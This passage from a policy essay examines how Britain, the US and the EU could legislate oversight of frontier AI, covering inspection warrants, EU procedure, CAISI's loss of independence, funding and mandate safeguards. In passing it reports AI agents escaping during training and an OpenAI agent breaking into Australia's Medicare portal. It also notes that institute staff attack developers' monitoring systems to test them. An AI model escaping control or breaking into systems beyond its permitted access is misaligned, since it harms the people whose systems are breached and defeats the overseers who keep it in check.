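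A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for legislation. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) called for one statutory body to oversee AI across the whole economy, with power to impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. That job is much broader than supervising a handful of frontier developers and would include matters such as biased hiring software. A body responsible for both could easily spend most of its time on the more common complaints.

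British governments normally respond to a Commons committee's report within two months, so a response to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January 2027. Ministers have so far avoided committing to a law. In September, the AI minister wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

On 30 November, twelve days after the Commons committee's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street says he wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Both measures are close to what the Commons committee wants, but Burnham asked companies to be transparent and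 responsible rather than requiring it. The Commons committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of early legislation point out that laws take time to write and that AI products keep changing after release. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, make both points about the human rights committee's plan and add that a single regulator might not understand how AI is used in fields as different as medicine and law. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, earlier British governments cited flexibility, agility and innovation as reasons for having no AI regulator. Existing regulators could adapt the rules to their own industries.

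This is a reasonable way to supervise a hospital's use of a chatbot. It works less well when an agent escapes during training, because no industry regulator is responsible for a model that isn't in use yet. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the British approach adaptable, but finds that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise they need. Laws also take time to write, which is another reason to start before a disaster, since a parliament that waits will have to legislate in a hurry.

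American companies object instead to following many laws at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimated that replacing state rules with a federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so it deserves little weight. Companies do have a fair argument for consistent definitions and a single reporting form, but it is a reason to pass a good federal law.

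The more serious worry is that a law could damage voluntary cooperation. UK AISI's access improved greatly without a law. In May 2024 a Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not access some developers' models, according to WiredGov. Two years later a minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

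A developer under a legal duty might hand over only what the law lists. UK AISI's staff now attack companies' internal monitoring systems to test them, with the companies' help, which a legislator might not have thought to require. If every request went through lawyers, the institute could gain a right to examine the finished model but lose access to the systems around it.

But UK AISI relied on cooperation, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. A legal right of access would have given Anthropic a reason to resist pressure from the US government, or at least made it choose between that government's wishes and British law. However, Anthropic might have responded by keeping the model off the British market.

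Developers have also kept making voluntary agreements after legislators imposed duties on them. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models. California's SB 53 was already in force by then, and the EU's rules on general-purpose models had applied for nine months. This is only modest evidence, since neither law gave CAISI power over the companies, but it suggests that they can cooperate with one body while another regulates them, as the Commons committee proposes.

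Some developers now ask for legislation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out principles for an AI law in a November essay, including testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A leading company may favour rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford, so its support does not prove that a rule is good. But Amodei's support does make Anthropic less likely to stop cooperating if Parliament passed such a law.

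Legislators could also freeze a poor method into law. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Laboratories later learned to detect much smaller traces of chemicals, and the ban began to cover pesticide residues that regulators considered harmless. A federal court ruled in 1992 that regulators could not make an exception for negligible risks. Congress did not remove pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

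An AI law could become outdated much faster. The FRONTIER Act regulates developers based on the computing power they use in training, but they may find ways to build dangerous models with less. The AI Kill Switch Act's exception for structured testing probably seemed sensible to someone who assumed tests were safe, but it was already out of date the day Lieu introduced the bill.

Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the powers in the statute and leaving the methods to rules that are easier to change. For example, a British law could give UK AISI the right to examine every frontier model before its release in Britain without specifying how to test it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold without a new law, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. This approach gives officials a lot of discretion, so they should have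 to publish their reasons and consult outside experts before changing a rule.

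## What limits an oversight body's authority

Some limits on an oversight body protect people and companies from misuse of its power. For example, requiring a judge's permission to search an office makes it harder for inspectors to harass a company they dislike, but still allows justified searches. Other limits only weaken oversight. If a politician orders an institute to stop publishing its test results, the public loses any warnings in them, even though removing a few sensitive details would have protected the companies just as well.

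A fair test of a limit on an oversight body's authority is whether a competent and honest body could still find a hazard and warn people about it. A confidentiality rule passes if it only keeps a model's weights secret, but fails if it also keeps secret the conclusion that the model is dangerous.

### Territory

Government officials cannot normally search an office or question staff in another country without that country's consent, and a developer with no offices, customers or money in Britain could ignore a British order.

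The French data protection authority had trouble enforcing an order against Clearview AI, an American company that identifies faces by comparing them with photographs it has collected online. In 2022 the authority fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in France. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the European Union. In 2023 the authority fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had obeyed the order.

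Most leading AI developers want European customers, which gives them more reason to comply with European rules. But a developer that left a market could still harm people there. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during internal work that OpenAI could have done without any Australian customers.

The territorial limit has a good purpose, since it stops governments from policing people who never elected them. Regulators can reduce its drawbacks by helping each other. Under a 2002 agreement, more than 120 financial regulators collect evidence for one another, but AI safety institutes have no comparable arrangement.

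### When American inspectors need a warrant

In September 1975 a workplace safety inspector asked to look around an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no, the agency had picked the business through its selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so Barlow kept him out.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled for Barlow by five votes to three in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The court held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes, so inspectors whom a company turns away normally need a warrant. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, inspectors would have almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when.

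Inspectors can meet the warrant requirement without evidence that the company has broken the law. They can show a judge that they chose the company under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often each type of workplace is due for a visit. They can also get the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

Companies in a few industries have less protection. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* concerned a junkyard that took cars apart, which police had searched without a warrant. The court allowed the search in 1987 because people who enter a "closely regulated" industry know that inspections come with the trade. It set three conditions for such searches:

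1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspectors need to be able to search without a warrant for the regulation to work.
3. The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before facing a penalty.

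The majority also noted that the court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, partly because they are not inherently dangerous. Little's *Opinion analysis*, a commentary for the legal site SCOTUSblog, said the decision appeared to narrow the exception for such industries.

### An unannounced visit to an AI company

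Suppose Congress gave CAISI the power to inspect. Inspectors arrive at a developer's office and ask to see a test environment and the logs of its agents, but the company refuses to let them in.

Without a warrant, the inspectors would have to leave. To get one, they could show a judge specific evidence, such as a complaint from a company attacked by an AI agent, or a plan to give every developer one random visit a year. In the meantime, if an engineer told them what she had seen at work, they could use her account without a warrant.

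The developer could disconnect the test environment from the internet in minutes, long before the inspectors returned with a warrant. When evidence could disappear that quickly, inspectors should get the warrant before their first visit.

An oversight body could demand the logs through an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval in advance. After *Patel*, the developer must be able to challenge the subpoena before anyone punishes it for refusing. The court said police could guard a hotel register until the hearing if they reasonably suspected that someone would alter it. An AI law could similarly require the developer to preserve a copy of its logs while a judge considers the challenge.

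CAISI might argue that AI development is closely regulated, so its inspectors need no warrant. The best support for this argument is a footnote in *Burger*, where the court repeats its earlier warning that it would be absurd if new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant. But frontier developers need no federal licence and face no regular federal inspections, so a court would probably reject the argument today. A court might accept it if Congress created a detailed licensing system.

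State inspectors may face stricter rules. In 1992, New York's highest court relied on the state's own constitution in declining to follow *New York v. Burger*, which allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses. New York's new AI office therefore could not count on that exception to the warrant requirement even if legislators gave it inspectors.

Requiring warrants in an AI inspection law would be safer than relying on the exception. Inspectors could get a warrant quickly, and a judge's approval would make it harder for a developer to claim that the government had singled it out for political reasons.

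### Procedural rights in the European Union

The EU protects developers mainly through hearings and appeals. Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give its developer at least ten working days to respond, although it can act faster in an emergency. It must give reasons for its decision. Before fining a developer, it must also show them its preliminary findings.

EU case law also protects companies from having to incriminate themselves. In a 1989 cartel case, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but not admit to breaking the law. If the same principle applies to AI, the Commission could ask OpenAI how many agents had escaped but could not make it admit that the escapes were illegal.

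The AI Act's confidentiality rules still allow officials to warn people. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. But the Act states that these duties do not affect officials' obligations to exchange information and issue warnings.

A developer can ask the EU's courts to cancel an order, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Appeals can take years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the courts finally ruled in 2024 that the Commission had failed to prove a large part of its case. But an appeal does not automatically suspend an order, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the market during the appeal.

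### How CAISI lost its independence

CAISI lost much of its independence in 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns days into his job as director after realising he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The administration did not explain his resignation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who indicated that the appointment was temporary from the start. Fall's departure is therefore weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's. The director of NIST became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

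In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to unnamed people, some of whom said other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence. The order gave agencies until about 1 August to set up a new testing process. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

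The White House also became more involved in CAISI's daily work. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The next month, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

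### Does closeness to the president help?

Being closer to the president could make CAISI more influential. Officials had largely left it out of their decisions to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and NDTV noted that it was not part of Gold Eagle, a White House initiative launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving CAISI's leaders. Supporters also hope the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money.

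A British example gives this argument some support. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who says that UK AISI's letter to the prime minister, along with a cyberattack on the welfare department, helped persuade him to take AI risks seriously. A technical report sent through several layers of officials might have achieved much less.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, makes a broader objection in the Associated Press story. He thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret, and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

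There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a CAISI finding, but such evidence would be hard to find now that the centre has stopped publishing.

American intelligence analysts have faced more direct pressure. In early 2025 they concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted President Trump's legal grounds for deporting alleged members. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard aide pressed analyst to redo intel on Venezuela gang* (2025) reports that a political appointee asked the senior analyst Michael Collins to "rethink" the assessment. An official who had seen the messages denied that this was political interference. Collins's council reviewed the evidence again and reached the same conclusion.

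The analysts resisted the pressure, but Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed Collins the following month. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, other analysts could see that a colleague had lost his job after upholding an unwelcome finding. CAISI's evaluators have also seen that their leaders can be removed quickly.

Publishing an institute's advice makes its closeness to government much less risky. Burnham asked UK AISI to publish its letter, so anyone can compare its advice with his decisions. If CAISI privately told Trump that a model was dangerous and he allowed its release, the public might never find out.

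### From safety to security in Britain

British ministers have also redirected their institute, but did so openly. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

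The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the decision to drop bias and warned that a range of harms could go unaddressed. For instance, an AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants can hurt many people without threatening national security. On the same day, the department also announced a partnership with Anthropic to promote economic growth, which made it easier to suspect that ministers were putting commercial interests first.

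The narrower focus is defensible for a body of about 100 people, since other British regulators already deal with discrimination and personal data. UK AISI can also still publish unfavourable findings about the dangers it does study, whereas the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments at all. But ministers could narrow the institute's work again at any time with another press release.

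### Money and staff

Reported budgets for the institutes differ partly because they include different things. The British figures below come from a New York Times feature, which The Indian Express published as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*; an opinion piece in Mint, *AI oversight*; and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The CAISI figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and from the news site Transformer, which counted the loan.

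| Body | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £360 million | Total government backing, as of May 2026 |
| UK AISI | £240 million | Money the government gave it in 2025 |
| UK AISI | About £66 million | One year's budget |
| UK AISI | £120 million | Additional money in the October 2026 Budget |
| CAISI | $10 million | Funding for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years |
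| CAISI | About $15 million | The same year's funding plus a loan |

The British totals probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. The annual budget is the best figure for a comparison with CAISI.

UK AISI's annual budget is about £660,000 (about $880,000) per employee, so it probably spends much of this on computing power and outside research. At the same cost per employee, CAISI's $10 million would support about 11 people. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, partly because the specialists it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

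### Dependence on the companies

Funding does not give an institute access to a model that its developer withholds. After Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, a British government spokesperson called the institute the best-funded in the world, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That was probably true, but the institute still did not have the model. The White House's 17-day request to withhold models later exposed the same weakness.

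An institute also has a reason to avoid offending the companies it tests if it relies on them to defend it in Washington. When the White House restricted CAISI in June, OpenAI was among the companies that urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. OpenAI may value the centre's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because companies worried that national security officials would delay their releases.

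In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million to a laboratory that will use AI to prepare for pandemics, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The government's share is £100 million. The laboratory could do valuable work, and nothing suggests that the money has influenced UK AISI's tests. But ministers deciding whether to regulate the two companies will know that doing so could put the investment at risk.

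Staff who hope to move from an institute to a company may go easy on their future employer, but research on American officials is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission generally found the opposite, perhaps because lawyers who hoped to work for private firms wanted to show their skill by pursuing cases aggressively.

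Those findings support rules on conflicts of interest but not a ban on hiring from industry. Burns could have sold any shares he held in Anthropic and stayed out of decisions about its models. Instead, the White House removed him over his former employer, which gave other experts at AI companies a reason not to apply.

### Safeguards a mandate could contain

A fixed term would let a director deliver bad news with less fear of dismissal. If the law had given CAISI's director a four-year term and allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect, the White House could not lawfully have dismissed Burns just for having worked at Anthropic. The law should also set a deadline for filling a vacancy. Fall's resignation would then have led to a permanent appointment instead of months under an acting head.

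American courts may not fully enforce a law that protects the head of an oversight body from dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. A court might treat the head of a small technical centre differently, because that person has no power over companies, but Congress could not be sure of that.

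A duty to explain dismissals would raise fewer constitutional problems but offer weaker protection. Presidents must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct in government. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving either. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

A legal duty to publish would have made the most difference in CAISI's case. If the law had required CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days, without details that would help an attacker, Cairncross could not have overridden it with an instruction. Outsiders could also now check whether CAISI's conclusions softened after its leaders moved closer to the White House. Officials might still hide results by classifying them, so CAISI should also have to publish how many reports it withholds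 and the reason for each.

Developers might be less willing to submit models voluntarily if CAISI had to publish its findings. UK AISI publishes selected findings and developers still work with it, which suggests that this risk is manageable. A developer should be able to see a draft, correct errors and ask CAISI to remove trade secrets, but not veto the conclusion.

Appeal rights mainly protect companies, so they would have done little for CAISI. A developer could use them to challenge an order to withdraw a model or a refusal to remove a trade secret from a report. They would have been most useful to Anthropic in June, when it faced an export control it could not easily contest in court. A mandate could also protect the institute's scientists by letting them attach a dissent to any report whose conclusions a political appointee had changed.

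Legislative review would have exposed the changes at CAISI sooner. The administration stopped publication in June, but Congress did not start asking why until August. A law could require CAISI to tell the responsible committees within two weeks whenever anyone outside the centre orders it to delay, change or withhold a report. Legislators would still have to act on the notice, and a committee loyal to the president might not.

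They should also review the whole mandate every few years, because a list of dangers written in 2026 will become outdated. Making the institute's existence depend on that review would be risky, since its opponents could then close it by delaying a vote.

Informal reporting to the White House is the hardest change to prevent by law, because a president's staff can always call an official. A mandate could require CAISI to record every contact with White House staff about a particular company or model and give the record to the congressional committees. The staff could still ask for advice or argue with a finding, but legislators would know about it.
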